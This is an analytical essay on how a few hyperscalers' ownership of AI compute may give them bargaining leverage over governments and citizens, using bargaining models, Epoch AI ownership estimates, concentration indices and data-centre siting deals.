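# Concentrated AI Compute and the Political Leverage of the Firms That Control It

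## Compute, leverage and bargaining power

To train an AI model, a developer processes very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, and each later use of the model requires further computation on the same kind of chip. AI compute means these chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. A few firms own most of it, and economists, political scientists, AI researchers and some heads of AI companies now debate whether this gives them leverage over governments and populations.

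Governments have long needed their people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gave them a reason to treat those people tolerably well. A government may also come to depend on the firms that control AI compute for investment, tax payments or computing services, and need these badly enough to give way to the firms. The fear is that governments will need their citizens less and these firms more.

### Compute and the firms that hold it

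*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the costs of developing an advanced model: accelerators (specialised chips), fast memory, networking, data-centre capacity, electricity, cooling, engineers and repeated experiments. Fixed costs of this size favour firms that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. The advantage grows over time because more compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next round of equipment. University researchers without industrial quantities of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best systems, so governments have fewer sources of independent advice.

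Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres, namely Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, whether they own their compute or rent it. Google is both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents much of its compute from hyperscalers, so it depends on them much as its own customers depend on it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

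### What leverage is

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by being able to withhold something that party needs. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses a small game to show why both the ability to withhold and the other party's need are necessary.

The game starts after a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for instance through a new tax. She can accept the loss, which leaves her with 0. She can exit, for a payoff of E, by withdrawing her support in any way, such as emigrating, moving her savings or voting for the opposition. Or she can protest, which reduces her payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took or ignores her, in which case she chooses again between exit and acceptance. Her staying is worth L to the government. Working backwards from the last move shows that the government gives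 way only if E is greater than 0 and L is greater than 1. She must have a better option than acceptance, and the government must value her continued support more than what it took, so even a citizen with an excellent exit gains nothing by protesting to a government that does not need her.

Between citizens and the state, the worry about AI is mainly about L, the value the state places on citizens staying. Between the state and the firms, a company takes the citizen's place in the game. A company that could build its data centres in another country has a high E, the value of its option to leave, and a government that counts on the company's investment has a high L. The influence this gives the company, even if it never lobbies anyone, is called structural power.

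In the game, a government ignores citizens who have no exit option whether or not it depends on them, so political quiet in a real country is poor evidence that its government does not depend on its citizens. Clark, Golder and Golder note that most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until 1989, when many of them left.

Leverage is different from wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes the two in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), treating the concentration of economic power as a separate problem from job loss or inequality. People could live comfortably on government payments and still have no leverage, because they would have nothing that anyone would miss if they withheld it. Market share is also a poor measure of leverage. A cloud company with half the market has little leverage over customers who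 can move to a rival in a week, while a small supplier may have a great deal if nobody else makes its part.

Leverage differs from persuasion in that it works without changing what people believe or want. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly separates economic forces from interference with public understanding, though the organisation expects each to strengthen the other.

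### The bargaining rule

In bargaining theory, working out how much leverage is worth to a party starts with its outside option, which is what the party would get if the bargain failed. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a woman selling her house who already holds a fixed offer from another buyer. That offer can raise the price she gets even if she never takes it.

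The standard rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who set it out in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Suppose that two parties can produce V together, and that without an agreement one would get *a* and the other *b*. Nash's rule selects the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible, where a party's gain is whatever it receives above its outside option. The two gains must add up to V − a − b, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. If both sides value each unit of output alike, the first party therefore receives

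a + ½ (V − a − b).

Each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of what the agreement adds. If one side has more bargaining power for other reasons, such as patience, it gets more than half of that added value, as Miklánek explains in his *Game Theory* lecture slides.

In a simple example of the link from citizens to the state, the citizens' outside option is worth 0. The economy produces 100 with their work, and the state and its machines could produce 40 without it. Agreement therefore adds 60, and splitting that gain evenly gives the citizens 30 and the state 70. If the machines improve until the state could produce 90 without the citizens, agreement adds only 10 and the citizens get 5. They lose five-sixths of their share, even though total output is still 100 and they work as well as before. The state doesn't have to dismiss anyone for this to happen, because outside options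 determine the terms even when neither side uses them. The loss of leverage may therefore not show up as a broken strike or a mass layoff.

The rule is simple enough to vary, and some of the variations are instructive:

| Output with citizens | Output without them | Change in the assumptions | Citizens get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | none | 30 |
| 100 | 90 | none | 5 |
| 100 | 90 | citizens take the whole gain | 10 |
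| 100 | 90 | citizens' outside option is 5 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 200 | AI also makes citizens more productive | 50 |

Once the machines can produce 90 on their own, the citizens cannot get more than 10 however well they negotiate, because their agreement adds only 10. The last row matters most to the dispute. It shows that if AI raises what people and machines can produce together by more than it raises what machines can produce alone, citizens end up with more than they had, even though their share of the total falls from 30 per cent to about 17. Pessimists about leverage must therefore believe that the technology will substitute for people more than it assists them.

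The rule treats "the citizens" as one negotiator, although millions of people would have to act together, and it ignores how long the dispute lasts. Muthoo stresses that the side that can wait longer gets better terms, and that poverty makes people impatient. His example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it faced the miners' union. Machines that can do the miners' work would also let the employer wait, but without relying on a stock that runs down.

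### What citizens can withhold

Citizens have bargaining power because they can withhold work, taxes, military service, purchases, votes, building permits and obedience. AI would affect these sources of leverage in different ways.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that modern states respond to their citizens largely because they need their work, taxes and military service. A government that wanted educated workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. States also need obedience, because even routine tax collection depends on most people complying without force, and police officers, soldiers and clerks can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. AI could weaken all of these needs at once if it does the work, supplies the tax base and automates the security forces.

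People's purchases give them leverage mainly over the firms. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a boycott is in principle a serious threat. But most people buy things with their wages, so if they lost those wages, they would also lose most of their power to boycott.

The law gives people a vote whether or not they produce anything, and it lets a local council refuse a data centre on behalf of residents who will never work there. In the bargaining rule, these rights lower the other side's outside option. If citizens could lawfully stop enough of the machines to cut the state's outside option from 90 back to 40, they would get 30 again. But a legal right needs someone to enforce it. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections might continue but lose much of their influence, because AI could change the economy faster than election cycles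 can respond and because lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that the state's practical dependence on its people may protect them more than voting does. They concede that this is hard to see because nobody has yet observed a society without such dependence, which also makes their view hard to test.

### The claim in four steps

Put together, the case for concern is a chain:

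1. A few firms own most of the compute that advanced AI needs.
2. Governments and users come to depend on those owners.
3. The owners, and governments that live on taxes from them, come to need citizens less.
4. The means that citizens still have are too weak to compel either the state or the firms.

Some insiders accept that power is concentrated. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident". The admission is notable because his own firm is one of those he was describing, but his unease does not show that governments yield to these firms.

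Governments can depend on the firms that own the compute. Amodei argues that data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He sees the effects in the government's opposition to AI regulation and in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government. The opposition to regulation may show that the companies have leverage over the government, but if they keep quiet because they fear unfavourable treatment, the government also has leverage over them.

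As the state needs its citizens less, they may lose influence over it. Drago and Laine call their version of this argument the intelligence curse. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likewise predicts that governments will become far less responsive once they no longer need their citizens' support.

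Whether citizens' remaining means are too weak depends on countervailing power, the ability of voters, workers, buyers or rival firms to limit what a powerful company can do. The conclusion depends on those means being too weak, which does not follow from the other steps. One of the two links can also hold without the other. A government that ran the machines itself, or commanded the firms that did, could stop depending on its citizens without giving the firms any leverage. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether AI companies or governments would end up with the power.

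### Three populations

In the game above, a government can depend heavily on one group of citizens and not at all on another, so three groups need separate analysis.

Voters in the firms' home country, which for the hyperscalers is the United States, have the most ways to influence them. They can replace the officials who tax and regulate the companies, and they next vote for Congress in November 2026. Because they act through the government, their influence depends on both their ability to hold officials accountable and the officials' ability to constrain the firms.

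Residents near an existing or planned data centre may be able to deny it a permit. This gives them direct but local leverage over the firm. If the firm builds in the next county instead, the residents have protected their own surroundings without changing how much compute it controls.

People in countries that own little compute can vote only for a government that must itself bargain with foreign firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British case in which income from AI flows to owners abroad. If those owners' share of the income stays constant, foreign ownership of the capital stock levels off near 70 per cent. It reaches 82 per cent if the owners can raise their prices as automation spreads, and 95 per cent or more if AI also captures a growing share of all output. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how much the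 prices a dependent country pays can affect foreign ownership of its capital. 80,000 Hours lists building data centres in democracies outside the United States as a possible remedy.

### Why the loss could be permanent

Inequality and corporate influence are old problems that societies have sometimes reversed. Concentrated control of AI compute could be a catastrophic risk because people might lose the means of reversing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore that influence. People could be alive and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense. Handing decisions to machines does not meet the definition as long as people can still take the decisions back.

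Past rulers who lost popular consent were vulnerable to strikes, revolts and desertion by their own soldiers. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all the economic and military work. AI systems could also keep carrying out a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign rival to fear.

80,000 Hours itself calls the economic routes to such an outcome "quite speculative". AI may turn out less capable than its developers expect, and competition may spread it widely. Most people, including most powerful people, would lose from extreme concentration and so have reason to resist it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the whole pathway. Nobody has shown that such an outcome is likely, so the case for treating it as a catastrophic risk rests on how large and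 lasting the harm would be.

Citizens' loss of bargaining power may be permanent, which also affects when to act. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges legislatures to tax AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, on the view that people can demand such a law only while the state still needs them. If the state never stops needing them, the downside of acting early is any harm a badly designed tax does in the meantime. But people who wait for proof that the state no longer needs them would have nothing left to bargain with.

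## Who owns and who uses AI compute

The case for concern begins with the claim that a few firms own most AI compute, which is also the easiest part to check. The claim matters mainly for the relationship between the state and the firms, because a government has better alternatives when it can turn to more independent owners. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. It estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because its data were not yet final.

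### Estimating who owns the chips

There is no public register of AI chips, and companies rarely disclose how many they have bought. Epoch AI therefore uses each chipmaker's revenue and estimated average prices to work out how many chips the company has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia, which has sold most of them, says its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia to help split that half between individual companies.

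Epoch then checks its estimates against the buyers' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13 per cent. The chips that Google and Amazon design are easier to allocate, and Epoch assigns all of them to the company that designed them.

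Such estimates can be noticeably wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. An error of that size moves the five firms' share by more than three percentage points. Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely. Outside investors may own part of a data centre that it assigns to one company, and lenders may have a claim on the chips. The figures also do not show which country the chips are in, which matters because a government has more power over a data centre on its own territory than over one abroad.

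Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Google and Chinese figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch's estimates for the other four hyperscalers come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

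| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17.5% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies together, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | under 5 million | about 24% |

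Google owes its lead to its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Without them it would own about as much as Oracle. Its share may have risen or fallen since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 report that Broadcom, Google's partner in producing TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, so Google may not own all the new ones.

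### A concentration index

Economists often summarise a market with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the owners' percentage shares. It is close to 0 when there are very many small owners and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. The five hyperscalers contribute

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240.

The other 29 per cent adds almost nothing to the index if many small owners hold it. No owner outside the five appears to be larger than Oracle, and if all of them were Oracle's size they would add about 140 points. The index for AI compute therefore lies between roughly 1,240 and 1,380. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized owners, which is between seven and eight.

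By this measure, ownership of AI compute is far from a monopoly. But the index is calculated as if every owner were an independent competitor. If the five hyperscalers acted as one firm, the index would rise to about 5,100, equivalent to a market of two equal firms. It also doesn't account for rental agreements. Microsoft controls more compute than it owns because it rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Like any measure based on market share, the index also doesn't reflect how hard it would be for a government to switch to another owner.

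### Owners and users

Google owns far more compute than its frontier laboratory uses, while OpenAI uses a great deal of compute but owns very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
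|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | parent company |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The estimate for OpenAI is better supported, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A separate calculation based on its reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate.

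The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had reason to distort a rival's figure when writing to its investors. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, though Anthropic may have paid less per unit of compute or added most of its capacity late in the year.

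Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some of these suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. Google rents chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind builds rival models, and in 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A government that wants to influence a frontier developer may therefore need to talk to the company that supplies its compute.

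Most AI compute probably goes to other uses. In a tentative estimate from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the five developers together had access to less than half of the world's total. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

The finding depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if a chip takes three months to go into operation after sale, or about 12 million if it takes six. The September medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the larger total and 51 per cent of the smaller.

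That share could grow quickly. Epoch offers a deliberately simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. They would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and around 80 per cent after five. Long before that, the companies that own the compute would depend on these two developers much as the developers depend on them, since few other customers could use the capacity if either left. Epoch doubts that the growth could continue once the developers had used up the available slack. Sustaining it would then require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level already near $1 trillion.

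### Why ownership concentrates

The largest owners can pay for much of their equipment with income from their existing businesses. In 2025, capital spending was about $110 billion at Microsoft, about $90 billion at Google and $72 billion at Meta, and most of that money came from software, search and advertising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A new competitor has to raise comparable sums from outsiders before it has comparable income.

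AI chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the compute sold by the end of 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips, so Google still depends on TSMC even though it designs its own. Big buyers do better in such a market, and Epoch's model assumes that hyperscalers pay Nvidia less per chip than the average customer does. Nvidia has reason to want more buyers, because some of its biggest customers now design competing chips. It has invested in CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and has agreed that until April 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell.

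Developers of large AI data centres must secure a site and a power supply well before the chips arrive, which favours companies that can commit early. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to supply about 1.5 million American homes. A latecomer with money can still secure sites and power on that scale, as Oracle did. Between November 2023 and January 2025, it signed leases for more than 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States, more than any other company.

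Strong borrowers also pay less interest. A $10 billion data centre built entirely on credit costs $500 million a year in interest at 5 per cent and $1.5 billion at 15 per cent. Two companies could therefore pay the same price for the same chips and charge the same rent for them, yet only one would make a profit.

### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Some smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, began to face such rates in October 2026. CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt, and the yield on some of its bonds rose to between 15 and 16 per cent, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Insuring its debt against default cost about 12 per cent of the insured amount each year. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* adds that this price implied a 60 per cent chance of default. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year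 to nearly $2.6 billion, but its net loss had also more than doubled, to $626 million, largely because of interest.

The trouble spread to other neoclouds, and credit became scarce for these companies, which were the most likely to reduce the hyperscalers' share. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, reported that the price of CoreWeave's debt had fallen again and that a Korean neocloud had made a poor stock-market debut, though analysts still saw other ways for such firms to raise money. The Australian neocloud Firmus withdrew its own share offering. Over the same autumn, according to a column in Mint, Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt in its first offering since 2017, and Oracle raised $20 billion from notes and new shares.

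Gartner expects the gap between data-centre costs and AI revenue to force more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to give up their independence by 2030. A takeover need not change the index much. If CoreWeave had the mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch assumes for OpenAI, its 850 megawatts would power roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of the world total. The index would rise by 140 points if Microsoft bought the company.

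CoreWeave depends on a few very large customers. Meta has committed to spend $35 billion with it through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion, and Microsoft also has large contracts with it. Because CoreWeave also has $50 billion of debt, it is in a poor position to defy these customers, so a government looking for an alternative to the hyperscalers could not count on it.

### The natural-monopoly dispute

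Concentration would be harder to reverse if AI were a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than two or more could. Formally, if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any split of output between two firms. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between two towns duplicates a large cost for little benefit.

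Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra fear something similar for the most advanced AI models. *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study by the journal *Economic Policy*, emphasises the cost of compute and the difficulty of obtaining data. Many websites now block the programs that collect text for training, which favours companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta that already hold a lot of it. Korinek and Vipra expect model developers to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with sellers of consumer products. They warn that one or two providers could come to control a significant portion of the economy and shape its regulation to suit themselves. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania adds a feedback effect, in which users supply data that improve the model and the better model attracts more users.

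Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for a little over $5 million. By one estimate they cite, the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Each further improvement at the frontier, meanwhile, takes disproportionately more compute. A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what its rivals' models cannot yet do. Goldstein and Salib also doubt the feedback effect, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which requires less user data.

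To illustrate their argument about fixed costs, they compare OpenAI's training cost of about $1 billion with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' requests and $13 billion of yearly revenue. One firm could serve these users for $6 billion, while two firms sharing them would spend $7 billion because each would pay for its own training. One firm is cheaper, but if competition did not lower prices, the revenue would cover the costs of seven firms and leave $1 billion.

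The result changes if research counts as a fixed cost. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, and it split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. That suggests a fixed cost nearer $8 billion than $1 billion, and with about $8 billion of inference added, even one firm would have lost money. Goldstein and Salib answer that followers can use the leaders' published methods without repeating the research. Epoch's 2026 finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months supports this. Their answer is persuasive for companies content to stay some months behind, but much less so for a company that wants to lead.

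Both sides are mainly arguing about AI models, and Goldstein and Salib explicitly set chips and cloud computing aside. A cheap model still needs compute every time someone uses it, so fast followers threaten OpenAI's prices more than they threaten the owners of data centres, who can rent to the followers too. Data centres also look less like railways, because doubling capacity means buying roughly twice as many chips and twice as much power, so having a second large owner wastes little. Bulk discounts and cheap credit still favour large owners, so a handful of them is more likely than a single one.

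### When competitors want the same policy

Competition among five owners lets customers switch providers, which should hold down prices and discourage poor service. Whether it also gives citizens more influence through their government depends on the policy.

If a government proposes a rule that would hurt only Google, and Google cuts back its investment, the other four can take over its sites and customers. The government then has little to fear, and the lower concentration index describes its position. If the rule would raise every owner's costs by the same amount, each of the five has its own reason to invest less, even without coordinating. The government's alternatives are then the owners of the remaining 29 per cent, including Chinese companies and neoclouds short of money, so the index of about 5,100 is the better guide.

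A government can look for policies on which the owners disagree. Korinek and Vipra recommend requiring dominant AI providers to serve customers without discrimination. If a legislature extended that duty to cloud computing, it would bind Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out compute. Meta has no cloud business and rents from Google, so it might support the rule. Probably none of the owners would support a tax on all AI compute. Breaking up the largest owners would change this little, because ten companies would have the same reason to oppose the tax as five. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful".

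Cheaper compute lowers the price citizens pay for AI services, but it also lowers the cost of replacing their work with AI, which reduces the state's need for them.

Firms that already own AI compute may gain from some of the restrictions that citizens demand. The Mint column argues that tight credit and local opposition to data centres could help Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demand for rented AI servers already exceeds supply, so slower construction would limit how much compute these firms can add, but it would also let them spend less and charge more for the capacity they have.

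## Bargaining over where data centres are built

The owner of a new data centre can usually choose among several sites, which gives it leverage over governments that want the investment. This bargaining mainly affects the link from the state to the firms. It also affects the link from citizens to the state, because officials often negotiate in secret with a company whose name residents do not know.

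### Why governments court investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that private executives in a market economy decide where to build, what to produce and how many people to employ. A government can forbid some of their plans, but it cannot order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who preside over a slump tend to lose elections, which gives them their own reason to look after investors. A summary on the blog Think in the Morning calls this power an "indirect veto" over public policy.

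Many of Lindblom's colleagues treated business as one interest group among many, alongside unions and churches. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Lindblom had shown why these groups are not equal, and had improved on writers such as C. Wright Mills, who had described how the same people ran both business and government. In Lindblom's account, investors can get their way without friends in office. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg, where the company dealt with a social democratic government.

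Structural power is hard to observe, since a government that cuts a company's taxes may fear losing the investment or may believe in low taxes. According to the theory, officials court investors because voters reward growth, so a company should have much less influence when its investment loses votes for officials. In the summer of 2026 the Democratic governor of New York and the Republican governor of Texas both paused new data centres, as The New Republic reported, although Texas had been one of the industry's favourite locations.

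### How a company chooses a site

A developer usually first looks for land near a strong power supply. It may use a shell company, a newly registered firm whose name does not reveal its owner, partly because landowners would ask for a higher price if they knew a company like Google was buying. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a developer called Sharka LLC. The Washington Post reported the following year that Sharka was Google.

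A company planning a data centre often asks local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before it tells them who it is or how much water and power it needs. It can then invite offers from several towns at once. The agreements prevent officials in different towns from sharing information, so none of them can easily check whether the company is seriously considering the other towns.

The offers usually include tax exemptions. A state may waive sales tax on equipment, which is worth a great deal to a company that buys expensive chips and replaces them every few years. Local governments may also reduce property tax. Texas passed a law in 2015 that gives large data centres 20 years of tax breaks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*.

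The developer also needs an electricity supply contract, which settles who pays for new lines and power stations. If the data centre later uses less power than it reserved, other customers may have to pay for the idle equipment unless the contract sets a minimum charge. A project can fail at this stage. Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause covering events beyond a company's control, over a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI. Raimonde reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups had complicated efforts to secure power for the campus.

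Finally, the town council or county board votes in public on the zoning and the tax terms. By then, officials may have spent months on the deal. In Midlothian, officials first spoke publicly about the project on the day they approved the tax breaks.

Some companies have begun to change these practices. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using confidentiality agreements by default. In interviews for AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, Google and Meta officials promised more openness, and the industry is offering to take fewer subsidies. A company that rents its building from a specialist landlord is still partly shielded from complaints about water and noise, which go to the landlord.

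### The price of a site

Suppose a project is worth 100 at the company's preferred site. Without a deal there, the company would get 80 from its next-best site and the town would get 0. Agreement therefore adds 20. Under the bargaining rule from the opening section, the two sides split that 20 equally, so the town gets 10 and the company gets 90.

The town's 10 is its total gain, including taxes. If the town's ordinary taxes came to 25, the company would keep only 75 and would do better at the other site. The town would then have to give up at least 5 to attract the project, and would give up 15 under an equal split. If ordinary taxes came to 15, the company would keep 85 and should come without a subsidy, but it could still obtain a tax cut of 5 by threatening to build at the other site.

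Confidentiality can cost the town most of its share. If officials wrongly believe the company's next-best site is worth 98 to it, they will think agreement adds only 2 and settle for 1. They may also not know how much the centre will cost residents. If noise, water use and higher bills impose costs of 12, a payment of 10 leaves the town worse off than having no data centre.

The rule assumes that the company's alternative is fixed, but other towns can improve it by offering subsidies of their own. If a rival's offer raises the value of the company's next-best site from 80 to 90, the first town's share falls from 10 to 5. Two states could both do better by agreeing not to outbid each other, but each would be tempted to break the agreement when a large project came along.

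### What the deals cost and bring

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the United States. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, found that a typical building employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 full-time once it is running. The state's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year, but the report credited the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of annual output across the state, most of it from construction and suppliers.

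In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry provided from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue. A county at the top of that range can use the money to pay for schools, but a dispute with the industry would be very costly. The auditors concluded that data centres were paying their share of electricity costs under existing rates, but warned that new power stations and lines could still add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

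Other states have given up large sums. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce counted $2.5 billion in tax breaks for data centres between 2017 and 2024, or about $310 million a year. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of business subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year.

Supporters emphasise benefits to the wider economy. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Jeannie Salo, who runs two energy and advisory firms, credits the sector with 60,000 new jobs and $10 billion of additional output in Tennessee. Such job totals include far more people than work in the data centres, and they do not show how many of them would have found other work anyway.

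Whether a tax exemption is worth its cost depends mainly on how many data centres would have come without it. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by exempted companies would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Timothy Bartik, who reviewed studies of business incentives of all kinds, concluded in 2018 that they change the location decisions of only 2 to 25 per cent of the firms that receive them.

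If the auditors' 90 per cent still held in 2023, Virginia would have collected only about $93 million of the $928 million without the exemption, because most of the taxable equipment would have been in other states. At Bartik's upper figure of 25 per cent, it would have collected nearly $700 million. Data centres probably respond to taxes more than the average business, since they buy so much equipment and many states exempt it. Bartik's range may therefore be too low for them, but a state that relies on the 90 per cent figure is treating the threat to leave as almost entirely credible.

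### After the centre opens

A company has less bargaining power once it has built its data centre. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how governments in developing countries offered foreign mining and oil companies generous terms to attract them, then demanded higher taxes or part-ownership after the companies had spent their money on mines and wells they could not take away. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

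In the example, the company could get 80 elsewhere before it built. If abandoning the finished centre would yield only 20, keeping it open adds 80, and the town could claim half of that, or 40, instead of the 10 it accepted before. The town's share grows only because the company's outside option is worse.

A long tax contract is meant to prevent this. If it fixes the town's payment at 10 for 20 years, the town can renegotiate only on matters the contract doesn't cover, such as when the company wants more water or permission to expand. The company can also fairly argue that without the contract, investors would expect to lose 40 and would demand better terms at the start or stay away.

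Texas may soon test how well such protection holds. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November 2026, promised to work towards repealing the state's 20-year tax breaks. A repeal that applied only to new data centres would let existing owners keep their breaks. If the state also withdrew breaks it had already granted, probably after a court fight, it would be doing what Vernon described.

Chips also weaken the town's position because they wear out or become outdated much sooner than a mine does. Companies commonly write off servers over five or six years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that his company alone receives about 40 per cent of capital spending by the large cloud providers and about 80 per cent of that by other AI infrastructure operators, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. The owner of a data centre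 therefore has to spend much of the money again within a few years, and can install the next generation of chips somewhere else.

If the company could get 60 by moving when its chips need replacing, staying would be worth 40 more and the town could claim 20. That is still twice the town's original share, because the company can't take the building and the power connection with it. Where power is scarce, the connection may be the company's strongest reason to stay, which would give the town more leverage than the age of the chips would suggest.

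### National dependence on AI investment

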